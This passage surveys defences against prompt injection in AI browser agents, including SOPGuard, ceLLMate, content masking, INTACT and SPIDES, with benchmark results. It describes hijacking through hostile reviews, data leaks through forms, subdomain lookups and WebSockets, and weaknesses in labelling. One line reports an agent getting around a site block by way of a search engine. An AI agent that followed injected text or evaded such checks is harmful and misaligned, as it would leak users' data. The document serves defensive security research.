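A shopping task shows the differences. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to collect laptop specifications from several retailers and compile them in a note-taking site. Suppose there are three retailers, strangers can post reviews on each retailer's site, and the note-taking site also holds the user's private notes.

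### One origin per conversation

Trail of Bits proposes that the browser keep a list of every origin the agent has read during a chat. An agent that has read nothing may send requests anywhere. Once it has read one origin, it may contact only that origin, and once it has read more than one, it may not send any requests. Nobody can tell which page influenced the model's output, so the design treats every page the agent has read as a possible influence.

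In the laptop task, the agent's list is empty, so it can open the first shop. It can then browse that shop's other pages, but it cannot open the second shop or save the first laptop's specifications to the notes site, because both are different origins. The user could start a new chat for each shop and copy the results into the notes by hand, which is safe but leaves the user with much of the work.

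Trail of Bits would restrict web search just as much. It would count a search as several origins and allow it only at the start of a chat, because results come from many sites and a query can carry data out. An agent that searched for laptop shops could describe the results but not open them. Attached files also count as separate origins, so as the rule is written, the agent could not open even the first shop's site if the user had attached a PDF of the office's requirements.

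In return, the rule gives strong protection that doesn't depend on detecting malicious text. If instructions hidden in a review take over the model at the first shop, the agent cannot open the user's webmail or send anything to the attacker's server. The rule could also stop the domain name lookups that got data past a list of approved domains in the company's own attacks, because a made-up subdomain is a different origin. To do so, the browser would have to block the lookup as well as the page visit.

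This rule ends the laptop task after one shop, so it is hard to accept Trail of Bits' description of the approach as flexible. The company says the idea needs further research and reports no test of it.

### How often agents carry data between origins

SOPGuard is less restrictive. Before building it, Wang and colleagues measured data leaks between sites with a benchmark called SOPBench. In the main tests, the agent first handles private information on one site, such as the delivery address for a recent order. It then visits a site with a different origin, where an attacker has planted text meant to make the agent post that information. A run counts as a leak only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted.

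The private information comes from ten kinds of site, including banks, email and pharmacies. The five destinations imitate X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms, which gives 50 combinations of source and destination. Most of the pages are synthetic, so the tests put no real data at risk. The researchers ran each open-source agent 100 times per combination, but Comet and Atlas only three times because they had to operate those browsers manually.

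The table gives the results for hand-written attacks.

| Browser | Models | Share of runs with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | GPT-5.4-mini, o3, GPT-5.4 | 17% to 100%, depending on the combination and model |
| SeeAct | GPT-5.4-mini, o3, GPT-5.4 | 22% to 100%, depending on the combination and model |
| BrowserOS | GPT-5.4-mini, o3, GPT-5.4 | 3% to 100%, depending on the combination and model |
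| Comet | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61% to 67% overall, depending on the model |
| Atlas | GPT-5.5 | 66% overall |

VisualWebArena and SeeAct are older research agents, and BrowserOS is an open-source AI browser. With the same small model, GPT-5.4-mini, SeeAct leaked in more than 80% of runs for 32 of the 50 combinations, compared with 21 for BrowserOS. The overall figures for Comet and Atlas each come from about 150 runs per model, too few to rank the two products.

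BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked private data in an average of 20% of runs when the destination was the imitation of Reddit, and in 98% when it was the imitation of Google Forms. Forms are meant to collect information, so supplying private data may look like part of the task. When an automated attacker revised the hostile text after each failure, the Reddit average rose to 54%.

Wang and colleagues also tested BrowserOS without an attacker. The destination page displayed a private page in a frame, and the user asked the agent to summarize everything on the destination page in a text box there. The agent copied data from the frame every time. Private pages rarely load in such a frame, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary browsing. When the agent visited the two pages one after the other and neither contained hostile text, it leaked nothing.

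### How SOPGuard follows data through a paraphrase

SOPGuard lets the agent read any number of sites but checks what it writes. Each time the agent reads a page, browser code stores the content in a database and labels it with the page's origin.

Matching text against that database would not be enough. If one shop lists a laptop with 16 GB of memory and another lists one with 32 GB, the agent may write that the second laptop has twice as much memory, a statement that appears on neither page.

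After each response, SOPGuard therefore asks the model which new facts the response contains and which database entries it used to derive them. Code then gives each new fact the labels of all those entries. The sentence about memory gets the labels of both shops, and anything the agent later derives from it inherits them. The labels survive a paraphrase because they are attached to a record of each fact's sources, not to its wording.

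Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard looks up the text's labels. If it finds no match, it asks the model for them. If any label differs from the page's origin, SOPGuard pauses the agent and shows the user a warning that lists the origins involved, with buttons to approve or deny the action.

In the laptop task, the agent can read all three shops without interruption. SOPGuard prompts the user when the agent tries to write the comparison on the notes site, because the text carries the labels of three other origins. It also prompts the user if the agent copies a model name from the first shop into the second shop's search box.

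Code compares the labels, but the check is not fully deterministic because the model helps assign them. SOPGuard could avoid relying on the model by labelling everything the agent writes with every origin the agent has read so far. But after the visit to the shops, even an unrelated edit to the user's own notes would trigger a warning.

Wang and colleagues measured the model's accuracy by dividing the number of labels in both the correct and predicted sets by the number in either. If a sentence came from two shops and the model labeled it with only one of them, the score would be 0.5. GPT-5.4 and o3 averaged at least 0.955 with data from two to ten origins, while GPT-5.4-mini scored lower.

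Some labeling mistakes are harmless. If the model omits one of the shops, the label of another still triggers a warning on the notes site. The dangerous mistake is to label private text as coming only from the page where the agent is about to write it, because SOPGuard then gives no warning.

### What SOPGuard achieved

SOPGuard reduced the leak rate in BrowserOS to 0.00, both with and without an attacker. However, Wang and colleagues treat any transfer the user approves as authorised, so that figure excludes mistaken approvals. Hossain and colleagues found that people often approve unsafe requests when a prompt gives little context, and naming the two sites may not help much.

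The researchers then tried attacks designed to mislead both the labelling and the agent. Leaks increased only slightly, and the automated attacker needed far more attempts. A stronger attacker might do better. SOPGuard may also miss some leaks, because the published design covers tools that type text or fill in forms but describes no check on opening a web address, which can also carry data.

SOPGuard increased running time by 2.07% to 5.79%. At the high end, the average task took 58 seconds instead of 55. The agent completed about as many tasks as before on four sets of tests, though five repetitions could easily be too few to detect a small loss. The extra questions to the model also cost money, but the researchers do not say how much.

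Scanning pages was much less reliable in the same study. Perplexity's BrowseSafe missed between 41% and 64% of the hostile pages, depending on the destination. None of the other four detectors had both few misses and few false alarms.

### Checking the request behind each click

Neither of these designs distinguishes viewing a laptop from buying it, because both happen on the same shopping site. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents ceLLMate, which tells them apart by checking web requests and ignoring clicks. A click at a given position on the screen could open a photograph or place an order, but to place an order, the browser has to send the site a particular request, whichever button the agent used.

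Rules that limit an agent's clicks and commands are easy to get around. When researchers stopped an agent from opening a site directly, it found the site through a search engine and clicked the result.

ceLLMate relies on an "agent sitemap", which lists a site's requests and what each one does. An Amazon sitemap would have separate entries for viewing the cart, changing it and placing an order. The site's developers or another trusted party then write policies that allow or deny these actions, sometimes under a condition. One example policy allows an order only if the total is at most $50. ceLLMate can also count orders, so that an agent cannot get around the limit by placing two orders of $49 each.

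Before the agent starts, a language model identifies the sites named in the user's request and selects the smallest set of policies the task needs. This model is not given any web pages, so a hostile review on a page cannot influence its choice. The user confirms or adjusts the policies once, and they stay fixed unless the user changes them.

For the laptop task, the user has to name the three shops and the notes site, because ceLLMate grants no access when the user's instructions don't specify the sites. The policies would let the agent view products and create a note, so it could finish the task without asking again. If a review misled the agent into ordering a laptop, ceLLMate would block the request that places the order. It would also block a visit to the user's webmail. Chrome's Agent Origin Sets also limit the sites for each task, but they distinguish only between reading and writing.

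### Evaluation and cost of ceLLMate

Meng and colleagues first tested whether models could choose the right policies for 209 tasks on shopping, travel and code-hosting sites. Three models chose correctly in 94% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of site. Accuracy fell to between 81% and 97% on shopping tasks when the models also had to fill in details such as a price limit. One model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart. Users are supposed to catch such mistakes at the confirmation step.

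ceLLMate's security test covered only GitLab, a code-hosting site. The researchers assumed that an attacker had already taken over the agent, and wrote scripts for 12 attacks, such as deleting a project or adding the attacker's access key. The user's tasks were to comment on an issue and to upvote it, so the policies allowed only reading and writing issues. ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks. The result shows that the enforcement code works, but the test included no attacks that used only permitted actions.

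A later study provides stronger evidence for sitemaps. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) built a modified version of ceLLMate's request checker into a larger defence. When the checker had only a list of the hosts the agent could contact, it blocked five attacks that involved another site, but all 14 attacks within a permitted site succeeded. With sitemaps for GitLab and Reddit, it blocked all 19. It could not block two further attacks because the harm lay in the wording of text the agent was allowed to post.

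ceLLMate's running cost is modest. A series of 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without it, 14.94 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries and 16.02 seconds with 300 entries. These are increases of 7.25% and 15%. An agent usually spends much longer waiting for its model, so users might not notice the difference.

The larger burden falls on websites. Meng and colleagues wrote the 51 entries in their GitLab sitemap by hand, and developers would have to update a sitemap like this whenever the site changed in a relevant way. The researchers compare the effort to writing documentation for other programmers. But Zingrillo and colleagues report that websites rarely publish agent sitemaps. Some may not want to, because they earn advertising money from human visitors.

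Software can draft a sitemap by exploring a site. In tests by Zingrillo and colleagues, the drafts covered every action needed for 18 of 25 tasks in one set and 18 of 26 in another. People would still have to review and complete the drafts. If a shop has no sitemap, ceLLMate cannot distinguish viewing a laptop from ordering one.

ceLLMate's prototype also has two technical limits. It is a browser extension that relies on other extensions not interfering with web requests, and a hostile extension like the one in BragJack could do so. It also does not check WebSockets, the lasting connections that many sites use for live updates. If the notes site saves text over a WebSocket as the user types, ceLLMate would not check what the agent writes.

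### Leaks within one site and tasks that cross sites

The table compares the designs on the laptop task, assuming all four sites have sitemaps. A hijacked agent might attempt the last three actions.

| Action | Trail of Bits' rule | SOPGuard | ceLLMate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the first shop | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed once the user confirms the policies |
| Read the other two shops | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
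| Search the second shop for a model found at the first | Blocked | Asks the user | Allowed if the policies include searching |
| Save the comparison in the notes site | Blocked | Asks the user | Allowed |
| Order a laptop at the first shop | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Type a private note into a shop's search box | Blocked | Asks the user | Allowed if the policies include searching |
| Publish a private note on the notes site | Allowed if the agent has read only that site | Allowed | Blocked |

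The main objection to using origins as the boundary is that they do not match what users want to protect. Many useful tasks require moving data between sites, and private data can leak without leaving the site that holds it.

Zverev and colleagues demonstrated both problems with SOPGuard. In a harmless task, the agent had to compare a product's price on a discount site with its price on a shopping search engine. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs because the product's name had to move from one origin to the other. In an attack, a private message on a social network led the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. The address and the profile were on the same origin, so SOPGuard never asked for approval, and the address leaked in all 25 runs.

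The researchers let the attacker dictate the model's actions once the model had read the message, so a real model might have resisted some of these attempts. They were also comparing SOPGuard with their own design, which blocked the leak every time. But the failure follows from SOPGuard's rule, whichever model the agent uses.

An origin can also be too narrow. If a shop's login page is on a different subdomain, a strict rule would treat it as another site. ceLLMate avoids part of this problem by letting developers list other hosts that their site needs, such as the servers that supply Amazon's images.

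The origin rule is only one of several measures that Trail of Bits proposes. It also recommends a separate browser for the agent's tools, which would contain no private messages to publish. For tasks that need an account, it suggests narrow tools that each work with one service, such as Gmail. A tool that could only add a note would suit the laptop task, but the origin rule would still need an exception for it, because the agent would already have read pages from three shops.

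SOPGuard lets the user approve transfers between sites instead of forbidding them, so the laptop comparison can go ahead, much as a person can copy text from one tab to another. In Wang and colleagues' tests, BrowserOS with SOPGuard completed all 100 harmless tasks involving pages from different origins. SOPGuard does not address leaks within a site, because it extends the same-origin policy, which was never meant to separate a site's private messages from its public pages.

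ceLLMate answers both parts of the objection better, because its policies can cover several sites and can separate the actions within each one. An agent with permission only to read messages could not edit the user's profile, so the attack on the recovery address should fail.

This protection does not cover tasks that include posting in public. If the user asks the agent to reply to a GitLab issue, ceLLMate allows the comment regardless of its content and does not track where the text came from. A hijacked agent could therefore post passwords from one of the user's private GitLab projects if the task also let it read that project. SOPGuard would miss this leak too, because the passwords and the comment have the same origin.

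## Research designs that label each part of a page

A shop's product page can contain the price, a stranger's review, an advertisement and the last digits of the customer's saved card. If all of it comes from one origin, SOPGuard gives it the same label. ceLLMate can distinguish viewing a product from buying it, but it does not track which text led the agent to act. Four designs published since July 2026 divide the page into parts so software outside the model can treat a review differently from a price.

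Zverev and colleagues illustrate the problem using a page that sells earbuds for £79. The latest review contains instructions aimed at AI agents, and the page also shows the customer's saved card, ending in 4471. The user asks an agent to buy the earbuds with that card.

### Hiding what strangers wrote

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that replaces untrusted content with placeholders before the acting model sees the page. The site's owner marks every element whose content they cannot vouch for, such as reviews and marketplace listings. On the earbuds page, the acting model would see the name, the price and the "Buy" button, with a numbered placeholder where the review was. The hostile review cannot mislead the acting model because the model never reads it.

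Some tasks depend on the hidden text. If the user wants the earbuds only when the latest review is favourable, the agent can ask an isolated model that reads the review, as in the dual-model pattern. The channel between the models is much narrower here, because the agent must choose the type of answer in advance: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or one option from a list of up to ten. Code rejects anything else, so the review's author may be able to change the answer but cannot send the agent a sentence.

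A false answer can still do harm. Nikolić and colleagues had a Claude model play an attacker who controlled every answer. Most of the attacks it found only made the agent fail its task, but two affected security. In one, the user wanted to invite a colleague to a code project. The agent went through the hidden project names, asking whether each was the right one, and a false "yes" led it to an attacker's project. On the earbuds page, the same weakness could make a bad review look favourable. An attacker would need to control many reviews to change an overall rating much, because the isolated model reads each one separately.

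In ordinary use on ten websites that the researchers built, agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, but at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On GitLab, agents gave up on four of 41 kinds of task because the answer had to be free text, such as a contributor's name. For these tasks, the isolated model can return text if the user approves it first.

### The effect of one wrong label

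The protection depends on correct labels. Nikolić and colleagues tested this on GitLab with 12 attack goals and an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time with no defence, 8% with a written warning to the model, and never with masking. When the researchers wrongly marked just one element as trusted, the issue description that contained the attack, the success rate rose from 0% to 6%.

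That figure probably understates the danger, because the attacks were fairly weak and usually failed even against an unprotected agent. The agent reads a mislabelled element in full, so its safety again depends on whether the model resists the attack. A stronger attacker who found the same labelling mistake could succeed much more often.

Labelling GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand took 15 to 30 rules per site. If a site's owner doesn't write these rules, a model can try to label the pages instead. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find the untrusted parts of each page from its structure alone, with the text removed so that a hostile post could not influence the labelling. The model found every group of untrusted elements on Reddit but missed about 7% on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab, and an attacker needs only one missed group in which strangers can write.

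*Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) also uses models to label pages, but limits how much of the page the model sees for each decision. To label a button, the model sees only the button and the containers around it in the page's markup, from the outermost inwards. If one of those containers has the heading "Customer Reviews", the model can label everything inside it as users' content before reading any of it.

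This works because sites usually indicate what content comes next, for example with a heading. In a sample of about 90,000 pieces of untrusted content from real pages, only 1.2% contained anything an agent could click or fill in, and only 0.1% did so without such an earlier sign. Models annotated this sample too, so the figures may contain errors.

Prismata removes content the task doesn't need and makes the rest read-only. It also disables buttons unrelated to the task. It cut the average success rate of three kinds of pop-up attack from 85.5% to 0.7%, while completion of ordinary tasks fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. But if the user asks for the best-reviewed earbuds, the agent has to read the reviews, and a hostile review can still influence which pair it buys.

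### Recording which script made each element

Iqbal objects that an owner cannot label everything on a page, because other companies' scripts add content while the page loads. INTACT, which Iqbal published in October 2026, therefore collects the information for labels in the browser. Before the page's own scripts run, INTACT wraps the functions that scripts use to create or change elements, so that it can record which script makes each call. If an advertiser's script writes a "Buy Now" button into a shop's page, INTACT attributes the button to the advertiser.

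The browser would normally attribute that button to the shop. Iqbal captured the landing pages of 1,270 popular sites and compared the browser's attributions with INTACT's. On average, the browser attributed 10% of a page's elements to third parties, and INTACT attributed 22.7%. Across all the pages, the browser attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the host site, including 90% of those that accept text.

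Chrome's plan to hide frames from unrelated origins has a serious gap. On the average page, only about a quarter of the third-party elements were inside frames, so hiding every frame would leave the other three-quarters visible, most of them carrying the host's origin. Many of these elements are harmless, such as cookie notices, and some come from a second domain that the site owns. A rule based on origins can't distinguish them from an advertiser's text box.

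INTACT also changes how the model reads a page. After a first pass to find the relevant part, the model considers one element at a time. It receives the user's request, the element's markup, and a log of the steps so far that contains no text from other elements. It then decides whether the task needs the element and, if so, whether to click, type or select. Code applies the decision only to that element, and only if the element supports the action. For example, code rejects a click on a paragraph outside a link or button, regardless of the paragraph's text. The user must also approve any step on a third-party element.

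Suppose an advertiser adds a note to the earbuds page telling agents to open the account settings. The model reads the note only while deciding what to do with the note itself, so the note cannot direct a click anywhere else. INTACT treats the hostile review slightly differently because it trusts whatever the shop's own server delivers, including customers' reviews. The review's text still cannot affect decisions about other elements, but INTACT would not prompt the user before clicking a link inside it.

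Iqbal planted one attack on each of 1,091 pages and told the planning model to obey any instructions it found. A conventional planner, which reads the whole page at once, followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% got past the planner, and these could at most trigger a request for the user's consent. Nearly all of them involved the attacker's own text field or button, often a "Continue" button that looked like the next step of a form. In 546 of the tests, the attacker asked for data from elsewhere on the page, and INTACT's planner never copied it.

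INTACT would have asked for approval in 112 of the 1,091 ordinary tasks, and in about half of those the reason was a cookie notice.

Iqbal's figure of 3.7% of tasks disrupted is an uncertain measure of how much INTACT reduces usefulness. It is the share of tasks for which a model rated only the conventional planner's plan suitable. The plans were never carried out, and the model doing the rating, which was also the planner, gave inconclusive ratings for about a third of them. It rated 10% of INTACT's plans unsuitable, compared with 4.9% of the conventional ones. Shopping tasks may be affected most, because a planner that sees one element at a time cannot compare two prices.

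INTACT is also slow. Its median planning time was 83 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner. Iqbal estimates that making the calls in parallel would cut this to 12.5 seconds, but has not built that version.

### Information-flow control

None of these three designs records who may see the saved card. Information-flow control gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label records whether the data comes from a source the user can trust to influence actions, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. When software combines data, the result keeps every restriction on its inputs. A sentence based on the price and the review is therefore untrusted, and only those allowed to see the card may read a sentence that mentions it.

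CaMeL applies this method to tools with known effects, such as sending an email. The method is harder to apply in a browser, because a click can have almost any effect and a page comes with no labels except its origin.

The strictest form of information-flow control, noninterference, requires that nothing an attacker can observe depend on private data. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) points out that this would forbid useful work. For example, a calendar assistant that replies to meeting requests has to reveal when its user is free. The usual remedy is declassification, in which a policy specifies what the assistant may release, but someone has to write that policy for each task.

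SPIDES, which Zverev and colleagues published in October 2026, replaces those policies with a general principle. The agent may send private data anywhere if nothing untrusted could have influenced the decision. Once it has read something untrusted, it needs the user's approval to send that data to anyone not already permitted to read it.

### SPIDES on the earbuds page

The user keeps a list of trusted sites, and SPIDES assumes the user has accounts only on those sites. Their owners label the pages, and an element without its own label takes its container's label. SPIDES treats everything on any other site as untrusted and public. The earbuds shop is on the list, and its owner has labelled the page as follows.

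| Element | Integrity | Who may read it | What the agent sees at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and price | Trusted | Anyone | The text |
| Latest review | Untrusted | Anyone | A placeholder |
| Saved card | Trusted | The user and the shop | A placeholder |

SPIDES also keeps a running label for everything the acting model has read. This label starts as trusted and public. Code hides any element that would make the label stricter, so the agent sees placeholders for both the review and the card.

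The agent can use hidden content in two ways. It can ask an isolated model to summarize the review, then pass the summary to the user without reading it. The summary stays hidden and keeps the review's labels. Or the agent can reveal the content to itself, in which case SPIDES tightens the running label, which never loosens again. Once the agent reveals the card, its context is still trusted, but only the user and the shop may read what comes from it. Once it reveals the review, its context is untrusted.

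Before each action, code applies one or both of two rules:

- The trusted-action rule requires that neither the agent's context nor the input to the action contains anything untrusted.
- The permitted-flow rule requires that the receiving site be a permitted reader of all the private data in the context and the input.

Clicking, submitting a form or opening a page on a trusted site must pass the trusted-action rule, because the user may be logged in there. The same actions on other sites, and typing without submitting on any site, need to pass only one of the two rules. If an action fails, SPIDES asks the user. The agent can always read a page but can never run its own code there.

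| Agent's next action | After reading the card | After reading the card and the review |
|---|---|---|
| Click "Buy" at the shop | Allowed | Asks the user |
| Type the card information into the shop's review form | Allowed | Allowed |
| Publish that review | Allowed | Asks the user |
| Type the card information into another site | Allowed | Asks the user |

If the user only wants the earbuds, the agent can reveal the card information and buy them without interruption. If the user wants the agent to consider the latest review first, the agent may have to reveal the review, and SPIDES will then ask for approval before the purchase, even if the review is harmless. A hostile review could get the agent to type the card information into the shop's public review form, since the shop is a permitted reader, but the agent could not publish it without approval. The same check stopped a recovery email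 address from leaking into a public profile, a leak that SOPGuard missed.

However, typing is harmless only if the site does nothing with the text until the agent submits it. Zverev and colleagues assume that sites wait, but some save or publish text as the user types.

SPIDES also doesn't stop the model from disclosing private data by mistake, because its rules are designed to protect the user from an attacker. As the middle column shows, when the agent has read nothing untrusted, SPIDES allows it to type the card information into an unrelated site or publish it in a review.

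SPIDES tightens the running label as soon as the agent reads the review. The timing matters because any delay would let the model act on the hostile text first. Dongol proved that if software withdraws the relevant tools at the first untrusted read and never returns them, a single injected action cannot add a leak to the agent's plan. The proof covers agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted, so it doesn't extend to SPIDES, whose model chooses its steps as it goes.

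### Testing SPIDES against a worst-case attacker

Zverev and colleagues built a test environment of 28 linked websites, including a shop, a social network and a search engine. They put 16 of the sites on the trusted list and labelled every element correctly. The test had 56 attacks and 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which required moving data between origins. The attacks came from hostile websites, users' posts and third-party frames. They ran everything five times with each of five models, two from OpenAI and three from Anthropic.

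The researchers assumed that the attacker controlled the output of any model that had read untrusted content. When a hostile instruction reached the acting model, the test software replaced the model's choice with the attacker's actions, so a good result could not come from a model that happened to resist. Six of the attacks supplied false data instead of instructions. The researchers used the models' real responses for these, which makes that part of the test less severe.

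The table gives the range across the five models. Zverev and colleagues created the extended version of masking for a fairer comparison. It lets the isolated model write free text but keeps that text hidden from the acting model.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% to 95.7% | 58% to 91% |
| SOPGuard | 53.2% to 73.2% | 58% to 93% |
| Untrusted Content Masking | 4.6% to 6.8% | 43% to 68% |
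| Extended masking | 0% | Fewer than SPIDES with every model |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1% to 86.1% |

Only attacks that used false data succeeded against ordinary masking. There were six of these, and between 43% and 63% succeeded, depending on the model, because a typed answer can be wrong and the agent acts on it without further checks.

SPIDES and extended masking both stopped every attack, and extended masking did so without ever asking the user for approval. But SPIDES completes more tasks. An agent with extended masking can never read hidden content, so it gets stuck when its next step depends on that content. SPIDES lets the agent read it and restricts what the agent does afterwards.

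With Claude Opus 5.5, agents completed more tasks under SPIDES than with no defence. Anthropic's safety filters had blocked some of the unprotected agent's responses because its documents contained passwords or phishing messages. SPIDES hid the passwords and messages from the acting model.

SPIDES needs the user's help to complete the extra tasks. It asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard, though SOPGuard asks less often partly because it has no rule against attacks within a site. The researchers also compared the designs after making each one ask often enough to give the same protection. In that comparison, SPIDES completed more tasks than either SOPGuard or ordinary masking when the user would give at most eight approvals per task. SPIDES cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, about twice as much as an unprotected agent.

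### What the zero depends on

The 0% result shows that the rules work when the labels are correct. Zverev and colleagues did not test labelling mistakes by site owners, which their default makes dangerous. On a trusted site, SPIDES treats an element as trusted and public if neither it nor any container around it has a label. If the earbuds shop adds a customer questions section and forgets to label it, strangers' text goes straight to the acting model. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, the section would stay hidden until the owner labelled it, but the agent could then do very little on a site with few labels.

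Zverev and colleagues compare the labels to accessibility information, which many sites already provide. But sites have a discouraging record on accessibility. WebAIM's *tolerating inaccessibility* (2026) reports an average of 56.1 detectable errors on the home pages of the top million sites, up from 51 a year earlier.

Site owners also struggle with existing security declarations. A content security policy sets which scripts a page may run. Report URI's *ten years of web security* (2026) found that 46.8% of the 170,057 policies the company surveyed still allowed unsafe inline scripts, which weakens the protection they provide. Site owners would also have to update labels for agents whenever the page's design changed.

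A site owner cannot label in advance the text that an advertiser's script will add to a page. The text inherits an untrusted label if the script writes it inside a container that the owner has marked untrusted, but anywhere else, SPIDES may treat the advertisement as the site's own content. Iqbal's crawl suggests that this would be common, since 86% of the pages had at least one third-party element that the browser attributed to the host site.

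The user also has to keep the list of trusted sites correct. If the user forgets to add the earbuds shop, SPIDES treats the saved card as public and no longer classes a purchase there as consequential. If the user adds a fraudulent shop, the fraudster can label hostile text as trusted. Someone who can recognise every fraudulent shop needs less protection, so most people would probably rely on a public list of reputable sites, which Zverev and colleagues suggest as a starting point.

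Finally, the researchers assumed an ideal user who approved every request during ordinary tasks and, during attacks, refused every request the attacker had influenced. For the false-data attacks, another model decided which requests those were. Real people approve many unsafe requests, and they approve more as they tire. An attack could succeed each time the user approves a request after the agent has read a hostile review.

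An approval can also be too broad. Dongol describes an assistant that needs permission to send a reply. If the permission covers sending in general, a hijacked model can use it first to send private data, and the user's reply then never goes out. Approving the exact message prevents this theft. SPIDES asks the user to approve individual actions, which is safer, but in a browser the exact action may only be a click on "Save changes", so the user also needs to see what the click will save.

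### Who has to do the work

The designs in this section and the previous one divide the work very differently.

| Design | Site owner | User | Models and browser software |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPGuard | Nothing | Approves transfers between sites | A model helps label the data |
| ceLLMate | Maps the site's requests | Names the sites and confirms the policies | A model selects the policies |
| Untrusted Content Masking | Marks untrusted content | Approves free text | An isolated model answers questions |
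| Prismata | Nothing | Nothing | Models label each page |
| INTACT | Nothing | Approves steps on third-party elements | A script records who made each element |
| SPIDES | Marks untrusted and private content | Lists trusted sites and approves risky actions | Code tracks the labels |

Prismata and INTACT could work on most existing sites because they need nothing from the site's owner. But Prismata depends on models to label pages correctly. INTACT attributes content without a model, but its recording script runs alongside the page's own scripts, which could tamper with it. A browser maker could prevent that by building the recording into the browser.

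Google has begun asking site owners for simple labels. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises sites that offer functions to agents through WebMCP to mark any function that returns users' posts or outside data as untrusted. It also advises them to mark functions with serious effects, such as transferring money, so that the agent or browser can ask for confirmation. Each label applies to a whole function, so a function that returns both a product's price and its reviews would get a single label.

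Google's labels also constrain the model less than those in SPIDES. Chrome for Developers advises people who build agents to tell the model about the untrusted label in its instructions, but the model can still follow the hostile text. In SPIDES, code withholds the text or restricts the next action.

Iqbal suggests that other defences could use INTACT's records in place of some labels. They could identify the advertiser's text that a shop's owner had no chance to label. But the records do not show whether a line of digits is a saved card number or who may read it, so the shop would still have to label its private data.
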